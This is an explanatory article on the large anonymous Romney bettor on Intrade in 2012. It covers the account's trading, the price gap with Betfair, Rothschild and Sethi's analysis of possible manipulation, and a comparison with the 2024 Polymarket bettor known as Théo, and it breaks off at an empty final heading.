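# The large Romney bettor on Intrade in 2012 and the Rothschild–Sethi study

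## Intrade's 2012 election market and its price gap with Betfair

Intrade was a Dublin betting exchange where people traded on the outcome of public events, including the US presidential election of 6 November 2012. During the campaign, one anonymous account bet almost $6.9 million on the Republican challenger, Mitt Romney, at prices above those on rival exchanges, and lost all of it when President Barack Obama won. The economists Rothschild and Sethi found the account in Intrade's trade records for their paper *Trading Strategies and Market Microstructure* (2015). They thought the most plausible motive was political manipulation, meaning trading to change the displayed price rather than to profit from the bet, but they did not claim proof.

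### Contracts, orders and margin

Intrade was a prediction market, an exchange where members bought and sold contracts with one another instead of betting at odds set by Intrade. A contract on Obama or Romney paid $10 if that candidate won and nothing if he lost. Intrade quoted prices as a percentage of the $10, so a price of 30 meant $3.00.

Quoted this way, a price can be read as a probability. Someone who gives Romney a 30 percent chance expects a Romney contract to pay $3.00 on average, so they expect to gain by buying below that price or selling above it. Trading pushes the price toward the level where the optimists' money balances the doubters' money. Rothschild and Sethi (2015) point out in *Wishful Thinking, Manipulation, and the Wisdom of Crowds*, an earlier draft of their study, that prices therefore lean toward the beliefs of the best-funded traders, who may know no more than anyone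 else. Traders could also sell a contract seconds after buying it, which they could not do with a traditional bookmaker's bet, so prices moved all day with the news.

Trades went through an order book, a list of offers to buy and sell, called resting orders, that no one has yet accepted. If the lowest offers to sell are for 500 Romney contracts at 30, a buyer who orders 200 at that price trades at once, and 300 remain. The price cannot rise past 30 until buyers have taken all 500. Similarly, a large resting order to buy keeps the price from falling until sellers have filled it or its owner withdraws it. The owner of a resting order risks a bad trade, because someone who hears news first can accept the order before the owner withdraws it.

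Intrade also required each trader to put up cash equal to their worst possible loss, called the margin, which it froze in their account. In Rothschild and Sethi's example, an Obama contract is sold at $6.00. The buyer could lose $6.00, so Intrade froze $6.00. The seller, who did not need to own a contract beforehand, received $6.00 but might have to pay out $10, so Intrade froze $4.00. Many financial exchanges require much less up front and collect more as prices move. Sethi (2012), answering a reader of his blog, explained that this would not have worked for Intrade's election contracts because a scandal, an illness or a death could have settled one overnight, before the exchange could collect.

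The margin rules applied to the two main contracts jointly. If the trader who sold Obama at $6.00 later sold Romney at $3.50, the two sales would bring in $9.50. Only one of the two men could win, so the trader would have to pay out at most $10. The worst possible loss would fall to 50 cents, and Intrade would release $3.50 of the $4.00. If the Romney sale had instead been at $4.50, the total would have been $10.50, no loss would have been possible, and Intrade would have released the full $4.00. Buying and selling equivalent bets at different prices to lock in a profit is called arbitrage. Rothschild and Sethi classed 40 accounts as arbitrageurs, which accounted for 16 percent of the trading in the two contracts. The busiest never had more than $9,877 at risk and earned $61,871.

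Because of arbitrageurs, the prices of the two contracts seldom added up to much more than 100, and buying Romney at 30 was in effect the same bet as selling Obama at 70. Anyone who wanted to keep Romney at 30 or above therefore also had to keep Obama at 70 or below. Otherwise arbitrageurs would sell both contracts and push Romney's price back down.

The market ran for two years from November 2010, during which about 6,300 accounts made some 287,000 transactions in 12.9 million contracts. Obama and Romney accounted for 7.6 million of those contracts. The rest were on other possible candidates, and trading in them faded after the primaries. In the last months, the best offers to buy and sell were usually only a penny or two apart per $10 contract, a sign of an active market.

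Journalists watched Intrade because it provided a single number that changed within minutes of a debate or a poll, and because such markets had a record of forecasting at least as well as polls. The political site RealClearPolitics published Intrade's prices, as the Australian news site Crikey noted on the eve of the vote. Sethi found it hard to imagine a major US election in which nobody compared the pundits and pollsters with the markets. The US derivatives regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission or CFTC (2012), sued Intrade for offering options to Americans outside a registered exchange. Intrade then closed its US accounts in December 2012 and stopped trading altogether in March 2013.

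### The Betfair gap

Betfair, a much larger exchange in London, offered practically identical contracts on the election. For the last few months of the campaign, Obama's price was 5 to 10 points higher on Betfair than on Intrade. Bettors could see this difference, the Betfair gap, at the time. In *Romney punters start to panic on Intrade*, a post of 13 September on a British political betting site, Smithson (2012) reported that Romney's price on Intrade had fallen from a high of 44 the week before but was still above Betfair's 32. Smithson wondered why anyone would take such poor odds when better ones were available elsewhere.

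In *The extent of price misalignment in prediction markets*, Rothschild and Pennock (2014) compared the highest bid for Obama on Betfair with the lowest offer on Intrade once a day through 2012. Whenever the Betfair bid was higher, a person with money on both exchanges could buy on Intrade and sell on Betfair for more. The bid was higher on every day of the year except two near the start. The difference was above 5 points on 64 of the 85 days from 14 August to the election.

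The gap also appeared in Romney's contract, which was priced higher on Intrade than on Betfair. At 4 pm Eastern Time on 3 October, a trader on Betfair was willing to sell it at 19.6, while buyers on Intrade were bidding 29.8.

The gap widened as the vote approached, when it should have been easiest to close because both markets were busier and an arbitrageur's money would be tied up for less time. In a blog post written just after the election, *Was Intrade being manipulated over the last month?*, Wiblin (2012) put the gap at 8 to 15 points over the final 48 hours. Rothschild and Pennock recorded a higher peak of more than 23 points at 8:05 pm on Election Day.

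Displayed prices can be stale, so Rothschild and Pennock also traded on the gap. Over eight days they put $3,686 into matched bets, choosing at random when to trade and which of two sets of contracts to use. They often got better prices than the order books displayed. On 16 August, for example, they bought Obama on Intrade at 56.6 when the lowest displayed offer was 56.9, and sold him on Betfair at 63.7 when the highest displayed bid was 63.3. The experiment returned 6.38 percent over three months after transaction costs. It had no measurable effect on the gap, which was at its widest yet at midnight after they had finished. Even a single position of $1,841.80 had no visible effect by the end of the day. There were evidently more orders available than those displayed, but $3,686 is too little to show what a very large arbitrageur would have encountered.

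Rothschild and Pennock's figures from the primaries suggest that Intrade's prices moved first and Betfair's followed, so Intrade was not simply the slower or worse-informed exchange. Across ten contracts, the best forecast of Betfair's price twelve hours ahead gave more weight to Intrade's current price than to Betfair's own.

### A worked arbitrage, and why so few people made it

For example, at round prices close to those of the final weeks, a trader might buy one Obama contract on Intrade at 70 and make a bet of the same size against Obama on Betfair at 80. Betfair charged 2 to 5 percent of a customer's winnings, with lower rates for heavier bettors. Intrade took no share of winnings and charged about $5 a month.

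| | Obama wins | Romney wins |
|---|---|---|
| Intrade: Obama bought at $7.00 | +$3.00 | −$7.00 |
| Betfair: Obama sold at $8.00 | −$2.00 | +$8.00 |
| Betfair's fee on winnings | none | −$0.16 to −$0.40 |
| Result | +$1.00 | +$0.60 to +$0.84 |

The trader owes the fee only if Romney wins, because only then does the Betfair bet win. At the 5 percent rate, making the Betfair bet about 4 percent larger would give the trader a profit of roughly 92 cents whoever won. Betfair's fee therefore cannot explain a 10-point gap. Wiblin estimated that, after all charges, the trade was profitable whenever the gap exceeded about 3 points. He had made the trade himself the day before the post, with colleagues at 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, and each of them cleared about $500.

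The trade required cash because the two exchanges did not recognise each other's positions. The trader had to post $7.00 on Intrade and about $2.00 on Betfair to earn those 92 cents. A profit of $10,000 would have meant locking up about $99,000, whereas an arbitrageur working inside Intrade needed almost no cash. Betfair dealt in pounds and Intrade in dollars, which added conversion charges and the risk that the exchange rate would move before the bets settled. There was also some chance that an exchange would fail while holding the trader's money, a worry that applied more to Intrade, which was smaller and less formally run.

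Depositing money on Intrade was slow. According to Wiblin, opening an account took a day or two, and a bank transfer took at least two more days and cost over $20. Customers outside the United States could deposit money immediately by card, but only up to $2,000 in their first month and $5,000 after that. Americans could not use cards. A rich newcomer who noticed the price gap on the Sunday before the election could hardly have had a large sum on Intrade by Tuesday.

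Most of Intrade's customers also could not make this trade, because they were in the United States and Betfair barred people there. Solman (2012), in *How to Make Money on the Presidential Prediction Markets*, interviewed André Júdice Glória, a Portuguese business student at MIT who traded price differences between betting sites. On 4 October, with Obama at 66 on Intrade and 73 on Betfair, Glória described this same trade and said he would make it if Betfair were not closed to users in the US.

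Professional investors faced lower costs and had ways to learn of the gap. Rothschild and Pennock presented their findings at an economics conference in October, and newspapers and well-known economists publicised it. But Rothschild and Pennock estimated that a patient investor could make $15,000 to $20,000 from the gap over the last few months, which was good money for a student but too little to interest a fund.

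All this explains why arbitrageurs left the gap open, but not why Obama contracts were always cheaper on Intrade. Rothschild and Pennock observe that the gap could have closed without arbitrage. Intrade's traders could have looked up Betfair's price, treated it as evidence about the race and bought Obama contracts on Intrade because they were cheap there. Either too few traders did this, or someone was selling the contracts as fast as they bought them.

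### The explanations on offer in 2012

Two weeks before the vote, an early draft of Rothschild and Pennock's *The Extent of Price Misalignment in Prediction Markets* (2012) left open two possible explanations for the gap. One was that the exchanges served separate crowds with different leanings, Americans on Intrade and Europeans on Betfair. Local loyalties affect prices in sports betting, and shares in the same company can trade at different prices in different countries for years. If Intrade's Americans included many hopeful Republicans, Romney contracts would cost more there, and the obstacles to arbitrage would keep the price high. Writing the day after the election, Sethi (2012) attributed the gap during most of the campaign to segmented markets, transaction costs and the difficulty of moving funds quickly. He believed that someone had manipulated Intrade on Election Day and the day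 before, but he had seen no sign of manipulation earlier.

The other possibility was a single trader with a lot of money and a reason to want Romney's price high. Wiblin thought this was more likely. About 600,000 Obama contracts had changed hands on Intrade the day before he wrote. If one person had made all of those trades and lost 10 points, or a dollar, on each, the cost would have been $600,000. The previous three weeks seemed to him to add about the same amount, so he supposed that someone willing to lose $1 million could have produced the whole price gap. These figures are rough, and Wiblin raised two objections to his own theory. Three weeks was long enough for somebody to wire in a large sum and bet against the manipulator, but apparently nobody had. No wealthy Obama supporter had tried to push up Obama's price in the same way, either.

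When Solman asked him, Glória would not choose between manipulation and the sincere conviction of Romney's supporters as the explanation. People outside the exchange had little evidence to decide between the two, because Intrade's published order books showed how many contracts were waiting at each price but not whose they were. Bids for ten thousand contracts at 30 could have come from one account or a thousand.

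## What the trade records show about the largest Romney bettor

After the election, Intrade's co-founder Ron Bernstein gave Rothschild and Sethi data on every trade in the market. Each record included the contract, price, quantity, time to the millisecond, the buyer's and seller's account numbers, and which side had accepted the other's resting order. They could therefore follow a single account from its first trade to its last and work out how much money it had at risk at any moment.

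The account numbers do not identify anyone, and they do not show whether one person ran several accounts or several people shared one. Bernstein wrote in a note that it would not be appropriate for Intrade to speculate about any member's motives, according to Raw Story's *One Romney backer may have lost 4 million* (2013).

### Versions of the study

Published figures about the trader disagree partly because they come from different versions of the study. The first draft, which Rothschild and Sethi posted in September 2013, covered only the two weeks before the election. It included about 84,000 trades in 3.5 million contracts by more than 3,200 accounts, according to Sethi's blog post *The Romney Whale* (2013). The draft was mainly about how news gets into prices, and Sethi called the discovery of a huge Romney bettor incidental to it, though the bettor attracted the press. By August 2014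 Rothschild and Sethi had extended the data to the market's full two years and 6,300 accounts. The *Journal of Prediction Markets* published the study with this larger dataset in 2016.

The first draft called the Romney bettor Trader A, as did Business Insider and other outlets that reported on it. In the published article, the Romney bettor is Trader B, and Trader A is the most active arbitrageur.

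### Trader B's bets

Trader B bought or sold 2,062,908 contracts in 22,738 trades, all in the two main contracts, Obama and Romney. The account was on one side of more than a quarter of all trading in those contracts. Its trades averaged about 91 contracts, twice the market average. It almost always bought Romney or sold Obama, and it kept nearly all of these bets until the market closed. The median holding time was six days, so about half of its betting must have come in the last six days. Its loss was 46 times the next largest, which was $149,998.

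Only 27 percent of Trader B's volume came from accepting existing offers. The other 73 percent came from resting orders, which wait for someone else to accept them. Accounts that bet on only one candidate throughout usually accepted existing offers for about 65 percent of their volume. Resting orders are not suspicious in themselves, since a patient bettor with a lot of money would use them to avoid driving up the price. But they also hold the price in place, and leaving them up during important news is risky.

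Rothschild and Sethi report that Trader B supplied a third of the money bet on Romney in the last two weeks and about a quarter over the full two years. Both shares exclude bets on Obama, which were on the other side of the Intrade market. The two-week share is higher because Trader B did more than half of its betting in that period. They also report that the account made more than a third of the bets on Romney to win and about a fifth of the bets on Obama to lose. These figures fit an overall share of a quarter if "money on Romney" includes both kinds of bet.

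Betting on only one candidate was normal on Intrade. Of the accounts that traded either main contract, 87 percent never switched sides, and they made up 32 percent of the volume. Many had little opportunity to switch, since more than half of all accounts made fewer than ten trades. Little can therefore be inferred from Trader B betting only on Romney. The account was unusual in its size and in how it placed its orders.

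### Why the trader worked both contracts

The day after the election, Sethi argued that frantically buying one contract is a poor way to hold a price. He said a manipulator needs large resting orders in both candidates' contracts, to put a floor under one price and a matching ceiling on the other. Rothschild and Sethi later called this arrangement a firewall.

Trader A traded nearly 4 million contracts, covering all 21 named candidates and a catch-all for anyone else. It offset more than half of its bets within the same millisecond, which only a computer program could do. Suppose Trader B had bid 30 for Romney and left Obama alone. If good news for Obama had then led other traders to bid 75 for him, Trader A could have sold one contract of each for a total of $10.50 and a certain profit. It could have repeated the trade until it had used up either the Obama bids or Trader B's Romney bids.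 Demand for Obama contracts would therefore have reduced the bids supporting Romney's price, even if nobody had set out to bet against Romney.

Trader B's offer to sell Obama contracts at 70 prevented this. Buyers had no reason to bid more than that, so the arbitrage programs had no profit to make.

### Election Day

At noon Eastern Time on 6 November, Obama's price was only modestly higher on Betfair than on Intrade, but the gap began to widen during the afternoon. At about 3:30pm Sethi noticed that Intrade's order books had become extremely lopsided. Traders were bidding for more than 40,000 Romney contracts at prices between 28 and 30, roughly ten times the number on offer. In the Obama book, more than 35,000 contracts were for sale at 70 to 71, with far fewer bids. At 3:41pm, more than five hours before Romney's price broke, Sethi wrote on Twitter that "someone with deep pockets" was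 trying to hold it above 30. His lecture slides, *Prediction Markets* (Sethi 2023), reproduce the message.

Rothschild and Sethi put the margin for these orders at about $200,000, which is close to the total calculated from the order prices. Bidding 28 to 30 for Romney ties up $2.80 to $3.00 per contract, or $112,000 to $120,000 for 40,000 contracts. Selling Obama at 70 to 71 risks $2.90 to $3.00 per contract, or $101,500 to $105,000 for 35,000. Together these come to $213,500 to $225,000. Intrade's joint margin rule did not reduce this total, because both bets would lose if Obama won. In his 2012 post, Sethi gave a figure of $240,000, counting Obama offers up to 72.

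At 7:30pm Obama's price on Betfair began climbing again. On Intrade, more than 15,000 Obama contracts were still for sale at the three lowest asking prices, at about 70. A trader needed about $105,000 to buy them all, while the seller needed only $45,000 to offer them. The firewall therefore cost less than half as much to maintain as to break, except for people who already owned Romney contracts and could sell them. Nobody could get new money onto the exchange in time to help.

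Over the next 90 minutes Trader B spent more than $375,000 holding the price. At about $3.00 each, that would buy about 125,000 contracts, well above the 75,000 or so in the lopsided order books at 3:30pm, so the trader was apparently placing new orders as others accepted the old ones. The gap with Betfair peaked during this period, at more than 23 points at 8:05pm. Since Obama's price was capped at about 70 on Intrade, it must have been near 93 on Betfair.

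Sethi's chart shows that Obama's price on Intrade held steady until about 8:45pm, then rose above that level shortly before 9pm, when the polls closed in Colorado. Trader B stopped trading at about 9pm. Obama's price quickly rose to its level on Betfair, and Romney's fell to single digits within minutes. About an hour later, Trader B resumed backing Romney at a much lower price, and prices on the two exchanges diverged again.

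This sequence is the best evidence that Trader B's orders affected the price. The gap closed at nine, when Trader B left, and reopened at ten, when Trader B returned, so other traders on Intrade had evidently been willing to pay more for Obama all along. Differences in opinion between Americans and Europeans could explain a lasting gap, but not one that closed and reopened so quickly.

### What the trade records leave out

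Bernstein's data include only completed trades, so an order that a trader withdrew before anyone accepted it does not appear. The data therefore cannot show how many contracts Trader B offered in total, how long the orders waited or how many of them the trader cancelled.

To fill part of this gap, Rothschild and Sethi used snapshots of the order books, taken every three minutes, that recorded the quantities at the three best prices on each side. The snapshots show the size of the firewall but not who placed the orders. The trade records identify an order's owner only if someone accepted the order. Other traders eventually accepted most of the orders that made up the floor and the ceiling, so Rothschild and Sethi could confirm that these belonged to Trader B. They could not identify who placed the orders that nobody accepted, and the snapshots left out orders outside the three best prices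 and any that appeared and disappeared between snapshots.

These limits matter most for the minutes around 9pm. Rothschild and Sethi write in their introduction that the orders "were removed" as voting ended in Colorado, but they later describe the firewall as collapsing. The trade records show only that Trader B stopped trading for a while, not whether the trader chose the timing by withdrawing the orders or buyers determined it by using them up.

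### The Pennsylvania explanation

A reader of Sethi's 2012 post suggested that Romney's price fell because of news. At about 9pm, news organisations projected that Obama had won Pennsylvania. Romney's main hope had been that the polls were counting too many Democrats everywhere, in which case he might have won the state. Once he lost it, traders knew that the polls were about right and that he would probably lose Ohio and Wisconsin too. The price could have dropped sharply at that moment even without manipulation.

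Sethi replied that the floor collapsed a few minutes before the Pennsylvania call. He thought that exit polls released hours earlier had made it fairly obvious that the pre-election polls were right. He could not believe that anyone betting for profit would be foolish enough to leave such large orders in place for hours while news was coming in.

Betfair's prices support the first two points. If Obama's price there was already near 93 at 8:05pm, bettors had absorbed most of the bad news for Romney almost an hour before the Pennsylvania call. The call therefore cannot explain why Intrade's price had stayed at 70 until then. It could still explain why Trader B gave up, since someone who still believed Romney would win might have lost hope then. The records show only when the account stopped trading.

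### Earlier signs

Right after the election, Sethi thought the manipulation had begun only the day before the vote. That day he had seen an offer to sell about 10,000 Obama contracts just above 67, which held the price down until a single buyer took all of it. The seller lost $33,000. The largest single trade in Intrade's records is also for 10,000 contracts and may be this one. At 8:19 that evening, Igor Z counted about $50,000 worth of Obama contracts for sale between 67.6 and 70 (*Prediction Markets*, a 2012 post on a traders' website). This would be around 7,000 contracts, a fifth of the number Sethi found at 70 to 71 the next afternoon.

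The trade records show that Trader B had been building up its position for months, and its bets in the last two weeks alone came to 1.2 million contracts. The snapshots also showed the same lopsided order books during earlier periods of heavy news, such as when Hurricane Sandy hit the US east coast at the end of October. Rothschild and Sethi concluded that the trader had probably distorted the price modestly for several days and more strongly in the last few hours.

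This is still a narrower claim than Wiblin's in *Was Intrade being manipulated over the last month?*, which suspected one trader of causing the gap with Betfair for weeks. Trader B's purchases in September and early October must have raised Romney's price somewhat, as any large purchase would. But the gap already existed then, and Rothschild and Sethi do not report order books or hour-by-hour trading from those months that would show a firewall.

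### How much the trader lost, and how much it cost to move the price

Several sums of money appear in accounts of the episode, and they measure different things.

| Sum | What it measures |
|---|---|
| $200,000 to $240,000 | Margin for the large orders in the books at 3:30pm on Election Day |
| Over $375,000 | Money spent on holding the price from 7:30pm to 9pm |
| Almost $4 million | Loss on bets made in the last two weeks |
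| $6,882,186 | Loss on all bets over the two years |
| Roughly $1 million to $2 million | Estimated amount overpaid, compared with Betfair's prices |

The first draft reported the loss of almost $4 million because it covered only two weeks. HuffPost's *One Trader Apparently Lost Millions Boosting Romney On Intrade* gave a range of $4 million to $7 million for those two weeks, but the upper figure is close to the loss over the whole campaign. The final figure for that loss, $6,882,186, is also the most the account ever had at risk, so Trader B lost every dollar it had in the market on election night.

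Most of the $6.9 million loss was an ordinary losing bet rather than the cost of moving the price. Trader B paid about $3.30 per contract on average and would have made a profit of roughly $13 million if Romney had won. The cost of distorting the price is only the amount by which Trader B overpaid. Rothschild and Sethi give no figure for this. As a rough estimate, if Betfair's prices reflected Romney's true chances, a gap of 5 to 10 points means that Trader B overpaid by 50 cents to $1.00 per contract, or between $1 million and $2 million for about 2 million contracts.

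The estimate depends on Betfair's prices being right and on the gap being about the same whenever Trader B was buying. On election night the gap was much larger. At its peak, about $2.30 of every $3.00 that Trader B spent was overpayment, so most of the $375,000 was probably overpayment too. Adding it doesn't change the total much. Wiblin's guess that a manipulator would need to be willing to lose $1 million was about losses from overpayment, and it was fairly close.

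Rothschild and Sethi end their section on manipulation by observing that someone could manipulate a prominent market for less than the price of a primetime television commercial. They do not say which sum they are comparing with that price. In his 2012 post, Sethi thought the $240,000 in margin was "probably less" than the cost of a thirty-second commercial. A year later, in *The Romney Whale*, he applied the comparison to the $4 million loss, but included the cost of making the commercial as well as airing it. The line stayed in the article after the reported loss had grown to $6.9 million, almost 30 times the $240,000 margin. The comparison fits what Trader B needed to hold the price for a few hours on Election Day, but not the loss over the whole campaign. The estimated overpayment of $1 million to $2 million is also several times larger than the margin.

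## Whether the trader meant to move the price

Trader B's orders held Romney's price up, but that does not prove the trader meant to do so, because any very large purchase supports a price. Rothschild and Sethi ruled out arbitrage with Betfair, which would have meant buying Obama contracts on Intrade, because Trader B was selling them. Three explanations remained: the trader thought Romney was underpriced, was protecting an investment held elsewhere, or was distorting the price on purpose.

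### A sincere bet

The bet cost an average of about $3.30 per contract, so it was attractive to anyone who gave Romney better than one chance in three. Partisans often overrate their candidate's chances. In surveys that Rothschild and Sethi cite, a quarter of George McGovern's voters in 1972 and more than 30 percent of Barry Goldwater's in 1964 expected their candidate to win, though both men lost by a landslide. Romney's race was much closer, and Rothschild told Raw Story that there were "a lot of people who wanted to believe" he was ahead.

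The main objection to the view that the bet was sincere is that Romney contracts were cheaper on Betfair. At the prices of 3 October, the same money would have bought 50% more contracts there. But Betfair barred Americans, and the trader may have been one, so Rothschild and Sethi say they cannot rule out a sincere bet. But a 2013 Slate article, quoted in Daily Kos' *Rigging The Intrade Market For Romney Last Year*, said a sincere bet could "most likely be ruled out" if the trader was rational and informed. A Romney supporter engaged in wishful thinking might have been neither rational nor informed.

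Sethi also objected that leaving such large orders standing during important news was risky. For most of the campaign, a patient believer might have accepted that risk to get a good price.

That answer does not work for election night. By about 8pm Betfair's bettors gave Romney roughly a 7 percent chance, while Trader B was still paying a price on Intrade that implied 30 percent. Intrade's price was that high only because of Trader B's bids. Anyone trying to buy Romney contracts cheaply could have withdrawn the bids and waited for sellers to lower their prices, which they did within minutes once the bids no longer held the price up. Someone without a Betfair account could still have looked up its prices. The trader also apparently kept renewing the orders, so had not simply forgotten about them.

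The trader's return at about 10pm fits a sincere bet better than an attempt to move the price. Someone who believed Romney would win might well have bought more of his contracts at the new, much lower price. A trader who only wanted to influence voters in Colorado would have had no reason to come back, because the polls there had closed an hour earlier. Rothschild and Sethi report the return but do not explain it.

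### A hedge, or a scheme to move share prices

A hedge is a bet that pays off when another investment loses money. If shares rise when a Republican wins, an investor who has bet on falling shares could hedge by buying Romney contracts.

There was good evidence from 2004 that shares did respond this way. On the afternoon of that election, leaked exit polls wrongly showed President George W. Bush losing to John Kerry. *Partisan Impacts on the Economy* (Snowberg, Wolfers and Zitzewitz, 2006) used the mistake as a natural experiment, because it changed expectations about the election for a reason unrelated to the economy. On TradeSports, a forerunner of Intrade, Bush's price fell from about 55 to 30. Futures on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, fell by nearly 1 percent. As the real votes came in, Bush's price rose to 95 and the futures rose by 1.5 percent. Snowberg and colleagues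 estimated from these movements that shares were worth 1.5 to 2 percent more under Bush than under Kerry.

A hedge of Trader B's size is conceivable. The account's contracts would have paid about $20 million if Romney had won and nothing if he had lost. If a Romney victory raised shares by 2 percent, that payout would have offset the loss on a bet of about $1 billion against the index, which a large fund could have made.

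Rothschild and Sethi tested whether the 2004 pattern still held in 2012. During the first debate, which went badly for Obama, his price fell from 71 to 66, and ended the day at about 65. If the pattern had held, shares would have risen, but S&P futures slipped. On election night the index rose modestly as news organisations called the race for Obama, possibly because investors expected tighter monetary policy under Romney. Rothschild and Sethi concluded that Romney contracts would have been an ineffective hedge at best.

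They call these observations "admittedly crude", and two events prove little. By the 2004 estimate, a six-point rise in Romney's chances should have lifted shares by only about 0.1 percent. Snowberg and colleagues report that half-hour changes in S&P futures outside regular trading hours had a standard deviation of 0.08 percent in late 2004, so ordinary fluctuations could have hidden the effect. Election night was also a weak test, because Betfair's bettors already thought Obama's victory very likely before the call.

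The test also cannot rule out an attempt to hedge. An investor might have relied on the longer record, since Snowberg and colleagues found that Republican victories since 1880 had raised share prices by 2 to 3 percent. A better argument against a hedge is that a hedger, like any other buyer, wants to pay as little as possible, so bidding 30 on election night made no more sense for a hedger than for a sincere bettor.

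Someone trying to move share prices, on the other hand, would have wanted a high price for Romney. They could have bought shares, pushed up Romney's price, and sold the shares if other investors took the higher price as good news. But in 2004 the stock market reacted slightly before TradeSports did, so share traders were evidently not waiting for the prediction market. If shares did respond better to Obama in 2012, the scheme would have lost money.

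These arguments concern the stock market as a whole. Rothschild and Sethi concede that the trader could have been hedging a narrower investment or manipulating a few particular shares. They cite a 2006 study by Knight, which found that in the 2000 election Bush's rising chances helped industries such as tobacco relative to others such as alternative energy. Nobody can test either possibility for Trader B without knowing what else the trader owned.

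Two other motives for supporting a price do not fit Trader B. One is to sell at that price, but Trader B kept nearly all the contracts to the end. The other is to avoid having to put up more cash, but Intrade had collected the worst possible loss in advance.

### Political manipulation

Rothschild and Sethi found a political motive most plausible. Spending on the 2012 presidential race exceeded $2.6 billion, so even the full $6.9 million loss was about a quarter of one percent of that. The trader may have both meant to move the price and believed in the bet. A supporter who thought Romney would probably win could have expected to help him and make millions as well.

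A higher price could have helped Romney by encouraging donors. Rothschild told Raw Story that candidates who look viable raise more money and attract more volunteers. After the Supreme Court's 2010 *Citizens United* ruling, a single hesitant donor could give an unlimited amount to a group supporting a candidate. But the evidence that donors follow the polls comes mostly from primaries, where they can switch to another candidate of the same party. Mutz also found, in the 1988 Democratic primary, that some loyal supporters gave more when their candidate was slipping. And Trader B made more than half of its bets in the last two weeks, when little time was left to spend new donations.

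Supporters who think their candidate has lost may also stay at home. Sethi mentions claims that early projections of Ronald Reagan's victory in 1980 reduced Democratic turnout in California, and that a premature call for Al Gore in 2000 kept some Florida Republicans from voting. A television network declaring a winner is much bigger news than a price on Intrade. The exit polls of 2004 are a closer comparison, because they changed the odds without ending the race. Snowberg and colleagues found no evidence that voting patterns later in the day differed in western states, where people had more time to hear that the exit polls showed Kerry winning.

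Finally, some voters may prefer a candidate who seems to be winning, which political scientists call a bandwagon effect. Van der Meer and colleagues (2016), in *Off the fence, onto the bandwagon*, showed 23,421 Dutch participants real poll results described in different ways. A party's standing in the polls had no effect on how people said they would vote, but more people said they would vote for a party when the description emphasised that its support had grown. The effect was no stronger among undecided people. Dahlgaard and colleagues, in *How Election Polls Shape Voting Behaviour*, list other studies that found bandwagon effects in France, Austria and Germany.

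These results only weakly support Trader B's method. The firewall kept Romney's price steady, so it could at most hide a loss of momentum. The Dutch experiment also measured stated intentions in a country with many parties, and its participants saw polls rather than betting odds.

Still, to have a motive, the trader only had to believe that manipulation would help. Campaigns act as if momentum matters. Shortly before the 1992 election, President George H. W. Bush's campaign, which was trailing, publicised a poll showing a much closer race, and Bill Clinton's campaign dismissed it as an outlier.

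### Colorado and the timing on Election Day

On Election Day, the widening gap between exchanges puzzled the forecaster Nate Silver. In a comment that Sethi quotes, Silver argued that such gaps should disappear once voting was over, because there was little to gain by influencing news coverage. Sethi replied that Election Day was the best time for manipulation, since the price had to hold for only a few hours. People in Colorado were still voting, and Florida, Ohio and Virginia were close. Sethi thought that losing Colorado would make a Romney victory virtually impossible, so a manipulator would keep Romney's price up until the polls closed there at 9pm Eastern Time. He wrote the next day that he had expected the price floor to collapse then, as it did.

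Sethi was right that voting was not over, but Colorado was less decisive than he suggested. With Florida, Ohio and Virginia, Romney would have had 266 of the 270 electoral votes he needed. Colorado's nine would have been enough, but so would the six from either Iowa or Nevada. Both campaigns also contested those two states, where polls stayed open until 10pm Eastern, so Rothschild and Sethi were wrong to call Colorado the last swing state to finish voting. A manipulator who wanted to encourage Romney's voters in every contested state should have held his price up for another hour.

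The trader may have reasoned as Sethi did, or buyers may have used up the orders. Either way, the timing is weaker evidence of a political motive than the trader's decision to keep paying 30 after Romney's price collapsed on Betfair. Rothschild and Sethi later became more cautious. In their June 2015 abstract they reported "a sustained and modestly successful attempt at manipulation", but by November they claimed only "evidence suggestive of manipulation".

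### The French trader on Polymarket in 2024

More is known about the trader in a similar case from the 2024 election. On 18 October the Wall Street Journal reported that four accounts had bet about $30 million on Donald Trump at Polymarket, a cryptocurrency-based prediction market that was closed to Americans. All four were funded through the same cryptocurrency exchange. The Journal suggested that the bets could be an influence campaign to create excitement about Trump, according to Mediaite's *2024 Betting Market Shifted to Trump by Just Four People*.

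The accounts belonged to a Frenchman who called himself Théo and said he had traded for banks. "My intent is just making money," he told the Journal in an interview that To Vima republished as *The Trump Betting Whale Speaks Out*. He believed that polls were underestimating Trump, as they had in 2016 and 2020. Polymarket investigated and concluded that he was betting on his personal view of the election. The Journal could not confirm that the money was his own or rule out links to a political organisation.

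The best evidence that Théo was sincere is the research he paid for. Joe Nocera described it in an article for The Free Press, which Packer (2024) republished as *How a French Whale Made $85 Million off Trump's Win*. Théo asked the polling firm YouGov to find out how people in three swing states thought their neighbours would vote, in case Trump's supporters were reluctant to admit their own choice. In Michigan, the roughly 1,200 respondents favoured Kamala Harris over Trump by 49 to 46, but expected their neighbours to favour Trump by 52 to 37. After seeing the results, Théo raised his stake to $80 million. He had approached YouGov by 15 October, three days before the Journal's report, so he did not commission the poll in response to it. The blockchain analysis firm Chainalysis estimated that he won $85 million (AFP, *Gambler hits US$85mil jackpot betting on Trump win*, Free Malaysia Today,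 2024).

Théo had much in common with Trader B. His accounts held about 25 percent of Polymarket's contracts on Trump winning the Electoral College, and Trader B supplied about a quarter of the money on Romney. Both consistently backed one candidate and moved the price. Sethi called Trader B "extremely sophisticated", but Théo was too, and he still made a huge bet on his own opinion.

Théo and Trader B treated the price differently. Théo spread his purchases over days and weeks to avoid driving it up, and Fortune (2024) found that his bets ranged from less than $5 to tens of thousands of dollars. When other traders noticed his first account and became reluctant to quote prices, he opened more accounts to hide his buying. Trader B kept huge orders visible while prices elsewhere moved.

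Théo was also paying close to the price on other exchanges. On 18 October, Trump was at 58 on Polymarket and 56 on Betfair, according to a RealClearPolitics table reproduced in Hot Air's *Too Weird to Check* (2024). Théo's buying may have influenced prices on the other exchanges, but the gap was much smaller than in 2012.

The size of a bet, its consistency and even the use of several accounts are poor evidence of manipulation. Paying to stop a price from falling, as Trader B did on election night, is better evidence, but trades alone still leave room for doubt. Théo's explanation is credible largely because of his polling, which does not appear in any trading record. *Different Markets* (2026), a legal paper on insider trading in prediction markets, similarly argues that trading data can show that someone had an informational advantage, but not whether they breached a duty in obtaining or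 using it.

### The trader's identity

Nobody has produced comparable evidence about Trader B's beliefs, because no reliable report appears to have identified the trader. Knowing who the trader was could help test all three explanations, since it might show whether they were an American who could not use Betfair, had investments that a Romney victory would have hurt, or were a major Republican donor.

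## Whether other traders correct a manipulated price

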